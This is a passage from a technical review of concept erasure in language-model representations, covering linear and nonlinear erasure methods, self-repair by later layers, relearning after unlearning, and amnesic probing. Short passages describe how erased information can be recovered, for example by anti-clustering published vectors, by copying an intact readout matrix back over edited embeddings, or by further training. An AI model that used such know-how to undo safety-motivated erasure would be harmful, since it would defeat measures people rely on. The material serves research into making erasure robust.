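The point (2, 1) gets the scores 3α, −α, −3α and α, so the class for the upper right quadrant has the highest score. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, makes this class e²ᵅ times as probable as the next most probable class, or about 7 times for α = 1 and 22,000 times for α = 5. The predicted class identifies the quadrant, which determines the concept. The same construction works whenever flat boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept.

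With two classes this can't happen, if guardedness is defined by accuracy. A two-class linear classifier divides the space at a single boundary, so guessing gender from its output is itself a linear rule for gender. If there are equally many men and women, and no linear rule for gender beats 50% accuracy by more than ε, then the share of men assigned to either class differs from the share of women by at most 2ε. Equal means alone don't guarantee a small ε. In the bell-curve example, the linear rule "above 1.57 means man" is right 62% of the time.

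Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell used R-LACE to delete gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. They then trained two classifiers together: the first assigned each biography to one of several invented classes, and the second predicted gender from that class alone. With four to eight classes, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. This is a demanding test, because the pair amounts to a small neural network that can learn whatever classes best reveal gender. Ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions leaked much less information about gender. But each of those classifiers had only two outputs, which is the case the theory's guarantee covers, so their results are weak evidence about a classifier with 28 professions.

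### What a projection does to the data it was fitted on

Johansson (2024) shows in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that deleting gender from a whole collection of vectors before publishing it can encode the gender labels in the data.

After mean projection, both classes have the same mean. Suppose one class consists of 3, −1 and −2, and the other class also has mean zero. Without the 3, the remaining two points average −1.5, so the 3 is 4.5 away from the average of its own class and only 3 away from the average of the other. Johansson proves that a classifier that assigns each point to the class with the nearest mean, computed without that point, never classifies any point correctly except in a tie.

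INLP had similar effects on documents labelled as positive or negative. When Johansson trained classifiers on one part of the edited data and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell far below 50% after a few rounds. With word counts, it fell to zero almost immediately. A document's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label. Zero accuracy is as informative as 100%, because reversing every answer gives the right label.

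An attacker can exploit this without any labels. Anti-clustering, which sorts points into groups whose members are as unlike each other as possible, often recovered the two original groups perfectly from the edited data, especially when there were many more dimensions than documents. It could do this even for random vectors with unrelated labels, so the deletion itself must have added the information. Meanwhile, one statistic for the overall difference between the groups kept falling, so anyone relying on it would have thought the deletion was working.

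This is consistent with the principle that one fixed map can't add information about the concept, because that principle holds for new examples, and here the map was fitted using the labels of the published examples. Fitting the projection on separate data avoids the problem.

### Kernel methods

One way to remove nonlinear traces is to apply linear deletion to a longer list of features. If we include x² as a second feature in the bell-curve example, its mean is 1 for women and 9 for men, and linear deletion can remove this difference. A kernel is a function that computes dot products in such an enlarged space without writing out all the features, of which there may be infinitely many.

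In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran the R-LACE optimisation in the enlarged space, deleted one direction, and trained a network to turn the result back into an ordinary vector. On the original GloVe vectors, classifiers predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy whichever kernel they used. After the deletion, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the deletion scored between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel.

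Deleting a concept with one kernel didn't hide it from other classifiers. After deletion with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with the same settings scored 59% on average, while one with different settings scored 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% regardless of which kernel was used for the deletion.

A made-up example shows how a classifier can still detect a concept after deletion. Suppose one group takes the values −1 and 1 equally often. The other takes the value 0 half the time and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, so a deletion that equalises the means of x and x² has nothing to remove. But a classifier that tests whether the distance from zero is exactly 1 separates the groups perfectly. Each kernel corresponds to a particular set of features, or a particular weighting of them, and a classifier can use other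 features or weightings.

The deletion did little harm to other information. With the Gaussian kernel, profession accuracy on the biographies fell from 76.93% to 74.19%. The correlation between the word vectors' similarities and human judgements was 0.400 before the deletion and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it for all kernels.

### How much could a perfect deletion keep?

Erasing gender in the bell-curve example is easy if we know each person's gender and the exact distributions. Dividing the men's numbers by 3 gives both groups the same bell curve, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than chance. For real activations, the edit would have to match the groups' full distributions in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. We would also need the label of every new example, or a reliable way to infer it.

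*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive a perfect deletion. Let X be the original vector, A the concept and Z the edited vector. The mutual information I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. If the edit uses only X, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Erasure is perfect when the edited vector Z carries no information about the concept A, meaning that I(Z; A) = 0. The information that Z carries about the original vector X is at most I(Z; A) + I(X; Z | A). Under perfect erasure the first term is zero, and the second can't exceed H(X | A), so Z can carry at most H(X | A) of information about X.

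If the words "king", "prince", "queen" and "princess" are equally common, identifying one of them takes two bits, one of which is gender. An edit that sends "king" and "queen" to one output and "prince" and "princess" to another keeps the other bit, rank, and reveals nothing about gender. This edit reaches the limit on how much information can be kept without revealing gender, because the male words and the female words have the same set of probabilities.

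If "king" makes up 90% of the male words and "queen" and "princess" remain equally common, the same edit reveals gender, because the first output is more common for male words than for female words. We can fix this by sending "king" to the second output at random with probability 4/9. Each output is then equally common in both groups, but the edited vectors keep only about 0.55 bits of information, compared with a limit of 0.73.

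The number of bits kept doesn't show which information survives. An edit that pairs "king" with "princess" and "prince" with "queen" also keeps one bit, but few applications could use that bit. The construction in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* allows any such pairing. It also assumes that the set of possible vectors is finite, that their probabilities are known, and that each vector belongs to only one group.

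With real data, the probabilities must be estimated, so the guarantee becomes approximate. The paper tests the method by deleting gender from GloVe vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's vectors for online comments. It measures leakage as information about the concept rather than as accuracy. The edited vectors leaked less than those from the linear and nonlinear methods tested for comparison, and kept about as much of the original vectors as the nonlinear methods did.

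### Recent nonlinear methods

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) minimise a measure of statistical dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to lower the dependence between the edited vectors and the concept while keeping the edited vectors strongly dependent on the originals. It can also use labels for information that should be kept, such as profession. A second step rearranges the edited vectors to make the information to be kept easier to find, and the two steps repeat.

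Akbari and colleagues kept erasing the concept until the best of several nonlinear classifiers scored close to chance. When the best earlier method erased gender from the biographies, nonlinear classifiers still scored 8 points above chance on BERT's standard vectors and 14 points above it after BERT had been fine-tuned to predict professions.

The loss of profession accuracy depended on the model and the labels. Obliviator erased gender with only a mild loss when it used profession labels on vectors from a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. The loss was more noticeable with standard BERT vectors and no profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender and profession information and need not reflect a link between them in the world. But some loss is unavoidable when professions really are associated with gender, because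 vectors that are independent of gender can't predict every profession correctly.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) edits the vectors in small steps. At each step, a neural network that predicts the concept shows which way to move a vector to make the concept harder to detect. MANCE keeps only the part of that movement along directions in which similar, unedited vectors differ from one another. This restriction is meant to reduce damage by keeping the edited vector similar to those the model could have produced.

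The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalise the groups' means. It then deletes the two directions in which the groups' spreads differ most, which deals with the problem in the bell-curve example. After that, it starts the small steps.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods on 13 language models and three concepts (gender, sycophancy and safety). For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they also measured how much the deletion reduced accuracy on a property that should survive, such as profession when the concept was gender. The table shows how accurately a newly trained neural network could still predict the concept, in percentage points above chance, under two limits on this drop in accuracy. Brackets show the number of combinations in which a method stayed within the limit.

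| Method | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.6 (39) |
| LEACE, then the two spread directions | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ with unrestricted movement | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (33) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (39) |

Deleting only two more directions halved the nonlinear concept information that remained after LEACE, so differences in spread explain much of it. Without the restriction on movement, the same procedure left more of the concept and did more damage.

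Gender was the hardest of the three concepts to remove without damage. MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on 3 of the 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, and on 12 when it could fall by five. Obliviator did not reach chance on any model under either limit, although Akbari and colleagues had reported chance-level scores on the same biographies with other models. The comparison between the two methods is uncertain because another table in *MANCE* counts only 13 combinations, instead of 39, in which Obliviator stayed within the one-point limit.

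The zeros also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. For every method that works in steps, Avitan and colleagues picked the step where the test score was closest to chance, so methods with many steps had many opportunities to reach it. They describe their scores as measurements with a particular kind of probe, not as guarantees.

No set of probes can guarantee that a concept is hidden from every possible classifier. Belrose and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe would detect but someone with the key could read. They conjecture that hiding a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information is infeasible unless we know in detail how the data arose.

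### Does the model use what remains?

All these tests train a new classifier to find the concept. But an existing model's later layers have fixed weights, which may be unable to detect nonlinear traces of it. In a related argument, Belrose and colleagues suggest in *LEACE* that nonlinear methods may not be necessary for deep networks, since networks seem to store features in linear subspaces.

Three results fit this view. The gap in the biographies fell to 0.084 with the old profession classifier and rose only after refitting. The ordinary two-profession classifiers leaked much less gender than the pair trained to reveal it. Finally, one test in the kernel experiments measured whether male names lie closer than female names to words for scientific fields. Its score fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 whichever kernel the deletion used, and the linear kernel did as well as the others,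 so removing nonlinear traces brought no extra benefit by this measure.

But those results concern single linear classifiers and distances between words. The later layers of a language model contain thousands of nonlinear units, and two suitable ones would be enough to turn a difference in spread into a linear signal. Belrose and colleagues also found that language models predict text much worse after LEACE deletes part-of-speech information at every layer. This suggests that the models use the linear information, but it doesn't show whether they also use the nonlinear information that remains.

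A direct test would apply LEACE inside an unchanged model, then also remove the remaining nonlinear information about the concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes further. It would need a control for the damage the second edit does to other information. Obliviator suits this test poorly because, as Avitan and colleagues note, its edited vectors may have a different number of dimensions from the originals, so they don't always fit back into the model. MANCE keeps the dimensions the same, but its evaluation used only probes.

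Even if unchanged models ignore the remaining information, that would not protect someone who publishes edited vectors, because recipients can train any classifier they like, including the small neural network that predicted gender with 97% accuracy.

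## Can later layers or further training bring the concept back?

A concept can return after deletion in three ways. Later layers can compensate for the deletion during the same run. Someone can change the readout (the weights that turn activations into an output) and expose a concept that the model still represented but that no longer appeared in its output. Or someone can train the model further until it relearns the concept.

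### Compensation by later layers

When researchers disable part of a language model, the output often changes less than they expect, because later parts make up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that test recall of a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. In each run, they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, with that layer's output on a different prompt.

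They compared a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with its total effect, which is how far that score falls when the layer is replaced and all later layers can respond. Without compensation, the fall should be at least as large as the direct effect, since later layers also lose an input. In most layers, the fall was smaller. A later attention layer had raised its own contribution, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

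Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in several model families on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have restored 0.3. This repair was usually partial and very erratic. The model could fail to compensate for the loss of a head on one word and overcompensate for the loss of the same head on another, so that it did better without the head.

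Some of this repair is a side effect of normalization. Before the final readout, the model divides the activation by its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. With S for the size before the removal and S′ for the size after it, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's own contribution)

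If the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. Rescaling offsets more than half of the loss without any change in later heads or neurons. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization alone makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Deleting a subspace by orthogonal projection also shortens activations, so it should cause the same amplification. This strengthens the surviving features but can't bring back the deleted one, because rescaling a component of zero leaves it at zero.

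Another part of the repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Disabling the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In over 40% of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, though which neuron did so varied across prompts. Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that each layer improves on a running guess, so a later head can finish a task that an earlier one did not complete.

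Both studies disabled whole layers or attention heads, and a head writes along many directions at once, so they are only indirect evidence about subspace deletion. The studies also measured a word's score, and a restored score doesn't show that the model represents the missing feature again. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the features return too.

### A reaction, or a brake coming off?

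Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied units much closer to single directions. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried 53–57% of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' signal gradually rather than just switching them off. On their scale, λ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 halfway between its values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement.

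They then measured how 81 later directions contributed to the answer. A backup that switches on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Instead, 68 of the directions followed a straight line:

contribution = constant + γλ

For 52 of them γ was negative, so they worked against the main neurons even in the undamaged model and did so less as the signal weakened. On this task, what looks like repair is mostly this weakening opposition, which restores the output without restoring the deleted signal. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Seven of the ten attention heads that their method could reach followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the signal. But both tasks end in a one-word answer, and for the true-or-false task they chose directions whose weights were visibly linked to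 words for truth or falsity, so real backups may exist elsewhere.

Their scale also shows why setting a direction to zero can do more than remove a signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Zero corresponds to λ = −3 for the true statement, far beyond the value for the false one, and later layers respond to that large shift. Setting the neuron to its average of 3 removes the difference without such a large shift. LEACE does the equivalent by removing only deviations from the mean activation.

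How strongly later attention heads suppress an answer can depend on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) gave six Pythia models sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". They disabled heads that retrieve the name until those heads' direct contribution to the score difference between the names had fallen by 0.5. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of the loss, while the largest, with 12 billion, was left with a loss of about 0.38. Later heads had been reducing the score difference by 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest could recover more by reducing this suppression. A deletion that seems harmless in a small model may therefore have a larger effect in a big one.

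Some evidence suggests that later layers also replace removed content. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer began to write partly in the missing direction. This happened mostly in the early layers. They warn that such inputs never occur in ordinary use and that the response may have a separate cause.

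A model may not compensate for a random control deletion the way it compensates for the deletion of a concept. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in an image model depended on what the disabled block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. If the same holds for deleted directions, we can't use a random deletion of equal size to measure how much the model compensated for losing the concept.

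### Reading the concept again a few layers later

We can test whether the concept itself returns by deleting it at one layer and training probes at later layers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this for parts of speech in a language model. After a deletion at any of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points lower than probes on the unedited model. In Fel and colleagues' work with bird photographs, the deleted background concept returned in a similar way.

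Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, applied LEACE to a model that helps estimate how far away galaxies are. They removed information about a galaxy's spatial extent (how widely its light is spread) after the first of twelve blocks of layers. R², the share of variation in spatial extent that a linear probe explains, fell from 0.903 to 0. Immediately after the second block's attention step, it was back up to 0.909, almost the same as the 0.912 in the unedited model.

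The concept was readable again, but not as useful as before. At the end of the model, the R² for redshift, which indicates distance, was 0.865 instead of 0.918. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels caused only about a fifth of this loss. So the later layers either recovered a poorer version of the concept or recovered it too late for some of the computation that depends on it.

Attention could be one reason the concept returns so quickly. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues checked the deletion on the average of all token activations, but attention can weight tokens unequally. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 at the first token and −1 at the second for large galaxies, and 0 at both for small ones. Its average is 0 for every galaxy, but a head that attends only to the first token can tell large galaxies from small ones.

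The model also stored the information more than once. One attention head in the first block predicted spatial extent with an R² of 0.767, and the other eleven heads together predicted it with an R² of 0.771. Disabling that one head barely changed the distance estimates. This is redundancy rather than repair, because the other heads already carried the information before that head was disabled.

### Why deleting one direction everywhere is not enough

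Deleting v at every layer keeps the concept from returning along v but places no restriction on the other directions.

Suppose an activation has three numbers and v is the direction of the first. The second number is 1 or −1 when the concept is absent and 3 or −3 when it is present, with each sign equally common. Its average is zero either way, so a deletion based on group averages leaves it unchanged. Two ReLU units in a later layer can compute its absolute value, which is 1 or 3, and write the result to the third number. A linear probe can then read the concept perfectly. Deleting v again doesn't affect the third number, because its direction is perpendicular to v. A layer can also bring the concept back by copying it from another token where it lies along a different direction.

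LEACE's layer-by-layer procedure fits a new deletion at every layer. If a layer makes the concept linearly readable again, along any direction, the next deletion removes it from the following layer's input. This procedure also deletes more directions, which increases the risk of removing other information.

Another option is to search for the replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds backup components by disabling each candidate twice, once with the main components working and once with them removed. Disabling a dormant backup has little effect while the main components work but a large effect once they are removed. One could make the same comparison with directions. If deleting a direction w changes the behaviour much more after v has been deleted than before, the model has probably started to rely on w.

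### Changing the readout

A projection has no inverse, so a new readout can't recover what lay along the removed direction. It can only use what remains in other directions, but that can still matter. For example, refitting the profession classifier after LEACE nearly doubled the gender gap. A readout can recover more when someone suppresses a concept's output without deleting its direction.

Samanta and colleagues tested this in their small networks, where features A and B lie on opposite halves of one line. They trained output B toward zero while keeping the encoder, which produces the compressed vector, fixed. If we ignore the other features, output B is

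ReLU(q × (strength of B − strength of A) + b)

In all 100 networks q was still positive after the training, so the network was still sensitive to B. But the constant b (the bias) had become so negative that the ReLU almost always returned zero. The table gives an example with made-up values, where the silenced network has q = 0.5 and b = −0.6. One attempt at recovery resets b to an earlier value of −0.1, and another replaces the ReLU with the absolute value.

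| Input | Silenced | Bias restored | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone, strength 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| A alone, strength 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The restored bias and the absolute value both raise the output when B is present. But the absolute value raises it even more when B is absent, so it doesn't recover the ability to detect B. The experiments gave the same result. On inputs that contained B, the mean squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.223 with the restored bias and to 0.229 with the absolute value, so the two changes would have looked almost equally good in a test that used only these inputs.

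AUROC shows the difference because it compares inputs with B against inputs without it. An output that is always zero scores 0.5, since every comparison is a tie. Restoring the bias raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, while the absolute value lowered it to 0.159, so the output was usually higher for the input without B. Even with the bias restored, the recovery was partial. At a false positive rate of about 1%, the output detected only 35.5% of inputs with B.

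The result changed when the encoder was also trained, at the same rate as the readout. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matching networks with a fixed encoder. The length of B's direction had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023.

Most of this shrinkage came from training the other outputs, not from the penalty on output B. When Samanta and colleagues took the silenced networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, B's direction still shrank to 0.0025. When they also left B out of the training inputs, the direction stayed at 0.2. B was independent of the other features, so its presence in the compressed vector only added noise to their readouts, and the encoder could reduce their errors by weakening it. A nonlinear probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722 after the full encoder training, but adding a little noise to the compressed vector reduced this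 to 0.502.

Restoring the bias requires a value saved before the silencing, so it tests where the information went and is not a general attack. It also worked much less well in networks with an extra layer, where it reached an AUROC of 0.538, compared with 0.787 before the silencing.

### Relearning

A permanent edit of the weights doesn't stop later training from restoring a direction. Let W′ be an edited matrix, so that vᵀW′ = 0. Write x for the matrix's input and g for the gradient of the training loss with respect to its output, which describes how the loss would change if the output changed. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

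W″ = W′ − ηgxᵀ, and therefore vᵀW″ = −η(v·g)xᵀ

When an edited weight matrix is trained further, its gradient along the deleted direction v is (v·g)x, where x is the matrix's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. This is zero only if v·g or x is zero. The edit didn't change the later matrices that read from v, so changing the output along v will usually still affect the loss, and v can reappear after a single training step. If the deletion is applied on every forward pass, training can't bring v back, but the model can learn to use another direction for the concept.

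In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied relearning in two-layer networks whose weights they could read directly. Each network learned a logical formula with several clauses, such as "variables 3, 5, 8 and 9 are all true", where each clause stood for a concept. The network output yes if at least one clause was satisfied.

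They erased one clause in three ways. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on examples without the clause. They then retrained the erased networks for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows the median number of passes before a network output yes for 80% of the examples that satisfied the erased clause.

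| Erasure method | Trained on erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never got there) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% of runs never got there) |
| Distillation | 17 | never | never |

The last column is the most interesting because the erased clause wasn't in the training data, so the networks couldn't have learned it afresh. George and colleagues reported a similar return in image generators in 2025. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, and further training mostly moved the weights along the same line as the erasure had. That suggests the training was undoing the erasure, but the measure of this movement doesn't distinguish backward from forward along the line, and it was nearly as high for clauses that nobody had erased.

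The test also counts only correct yes answers, a weakness that Samanta and colleagues avoided, so a network that output yes for every input would score 100%. This matters most in the first column, where every training example satisfied the erased clause and the right answer was always yes.

### Relearning in language models

Many erasure methods edit only the MLP layers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* tests whether knowledge in the token embeddings, the model's initial vectors for tokens, makes relearning easier. Its method, EMBER, expresses the embeddings as sums of shared features, each used by only a few tokens. It finds the features that occur mainly in tokens related to the concept, such as "Hogwarts" for *Harry Potter*, and subtracts them from those tokens' embeddings. It edits at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

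The paper erased 18 concepts from two models, then trained the models on a few paragraphs about each concept. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the concepts, where guessing would score 25%. Before erasure, Llama scored 84.4% and Gemma 73.3%. CRISP trains a model to suppress autoencoder features related to the concept. SNMF is the closest to subspace deletion because it finds directions for the concept in the MLP layers and deletes them from the weights.

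| Method | Llama, erased | Llama, relearned | Gemma, erased | Gemma, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8 | 70 | 43.4 | 56 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 47 | 29.9 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76 | 32.9 | 55 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 52 | 29.2 | 42 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 35 | 37.7 | about 44 |

The two RMU results on Llama show that accuracy right after an erasure is a poor guide to what remains. Both models scored slightly below chance at that point, but after the same further training, one scored 70% and the other 47%. With SNMF and EMBER combined, accuracy recovered by only about six points on either model.

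These figures describe recovery through training, but someone with the weights may have quicker options. Before the edit, Gemma uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its final readout. EMBER edits only the embeddings, so an attacker could copy the intact readout matrix back over them. Models that start with separate matrices don't have this weakness.

### Leftover knowledge or fast learning?

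A model that relearns a concept quickly may have kept some of it, or the concept may just be easy to learn. To separate these explanations, we need to give the same further training to the erased model and to a control model that never learned the concept but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the erased model learns the concept faster than the control, the erasure left something useful behind.

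Suppose the control for the Llama model that relearned to 35% scored 28% after training on the same paragraphs. The erased model's seven-point lead would then be evidence of leftover knowledge. If the control scored 50%, the erasure would have made the concept harder to learn than it is for a model that never learned it. That might be desirable in a safety measure, but it would be damage to the model's ability to learn, not evidence of a cleaner deletion.

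The distilled networks of Kodama and colleagues come close to such a control, since they never trained on examples of the erased clause. They needed 17 passes through examples of that clause to relearn it, while networks erased by the other methods needed 7 and 10, which suggests that the other methods left something behind. But the distilled networks did not relearn the clause from the full data set within 60 passes, so they may have been unusually poor at learning new clauses. If so, the comparison exaggerates how much the other methods left. A network trained from scratch on the other clauses would be a better control.

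Retraining a large language model without *Harry Potter* would be very expensive. Researchers could more cheaply teach invented facts to one copy of a model, erase them, and compare how it relearns them with how a copy that never saw them learns them. The second copy is an exact control, but facts learned in a short round of training may be easier to erase than knowledge learned in pretraining.

For real concepts, researchers can instead train the erased model on some facts about the concept and test it on others that the training text neither states nor implies. A large improvement on the untrained facts is hard to explain as new learning. Part of the improvement could still come from practice with the question format, so the test should also include equally difficult questions about a subject the model never knew.

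## Does a change in behaviour after a deletion come from the concept or from other damage?

To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers delete the concept and check whether the network gets worse at its task. If the deletion also damages other information, the network could get worse even if it doesn't use the concept.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* developed this test on BERT, which predicts words from their context. It used INLP to delete a grammatical property from BERT's final vectors, then passed the edited vectors to the output layer. A fall in word-prediction accuracy would suggest that the output layer had relied on the property.

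When the word was visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly 94.1% of the time. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced this to 61.9%. Deleting information about where phrases begin did not reduce BERT's accuracy, even though a probe could find the beginnings with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the deletion reduced BERT's accuracy.

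To check that the loss came from the property, the method also deletes as many random directions as INLP did, as a control. For coarse parts of speech, deleting 264 random directions left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the loss after INLP depended on which directions it deleted.

Another check restores the deleted property by attaching a vector for each word's correct label to the edited activation, then training the output layer further. If the deletion removed only that property, accuracy should recover fully. For coarse parts of speech, accuracy reached 97.3%, higher than before the deletion. But the same labels and training also improved the unedited model by three to four points, so a full recovery would be 97% to 98%. After the deletion of grammatical roles, such as subject and object, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to delete those roles,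 so it almost certainly removed much other information too. Even a full recovery doesn't prove that the deletion removed only the intended property, because the output layer may learn to use the labels to make up for other losses.

The kinds of mistakes BERT made are better evidence that the deletion worked as intended. In another version of the test, which hid the word BERT had to predict, deleting part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82.3% to 16.6%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT began to predict nouns and verbs where the sentence needed a function word, for example "rotate" instead of "and". General damage is an unlikely explanation, because a control deletion left accuracy on conjunctions and determiners above 72%.

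### The same test with fewer dimensions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each deletion. Before any deletion, it did so 94.1% of the time. Each control deleted the same number of directions as the method beside it, but chose them at random.

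| Deleted property | INLP | Control for INLP | LEACE | Control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical roles | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Deleting grammatical roles with INLP makes BERT seem to depend on them almost completely, but deleting them with LEACE lowers performance by about seven points. Mean projection lowers performance by three to seven points more than LEACE on each property.

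For two of the three properties, random deletions did more harm than INLP, so Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that the INLP results can't show that BERT uses those properties. But a random deletion of equal size isn't a useful control when INLP removes nearly the whole space, because it will almost inevitably do more harm. The control for grammatical roles deleted 779 random directions from a space with 768 dimensions, which left nothing to predict words from. The control for fine parts of speech deleted 765 and left three dimensions. When INLP removed 585 dimensions for that property in the original study, the control still scored 56.5%.

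*LEACE* had already repeated the experiment at each of BERT's layers, using 18 part-of-speech labels. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, nearly half the space, yet a probe could still predict parts of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

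Someone who used INLP alone would therefore have placed BERT's use of parts of speech in the wrong half of the network. *Amnesic Probing* also found the largest effect at layer 11, even though it used INLP. It subtracted the loss caused by a control deletion, which may have corrected for much of the collateral damage. When the input hid the word, however, the largest effect was around layer 3, so the layer with the largest effect depends on the task as well as the method.

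The layer where deletion has the greatest effect may also not be the layer where BERT uses parts of speech most. Later layers can recover much of the information deleted at an early layer, but they have little opportunity to do so after a deletion at layer 11.

### Concept scrubbing

To prevent such recovery, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. INLP isn't suitable because it removes so much at each layer that the model produces gibberish.

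Researchers have to fit the deletions in order, from the first layer to the last. In a made-up example, the average activations with and without the concept differ by (2, 1) at the second layer of the unedited model. The residual stream carried (2, 0) forward, and the first layer added (0, 1). Deleting the concept before the first layer removes the (2, 0), but the layer may still add (0, 1) because it can compute the concept from a nonlinear trace that the deletion leaves behind. The second deletion would then have to be fitted to (0, 1) instead of (2, 1).

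An orthogonal deletion fitted to the unedited model would remove the direction (2, 1). It would turn the difference of (0, 1) that remains after the first edit into (−0.4, 0.8), which a linear probe could still detect. A deletion fitted after the first edit would remove the difference completely.

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, using labels from an automatic tagger. They used about four million tokens to fit the deletions and another four million to test them. The table shows bits per byte, the number of bits a program would need to store each byte of text if it used the model's predictions to compress it. Lower is better. The controls deleted random subspaces of the same size at every layer, and the last column shows the result for predictions based only on how common each token is.

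| Model | Untouched | Control | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
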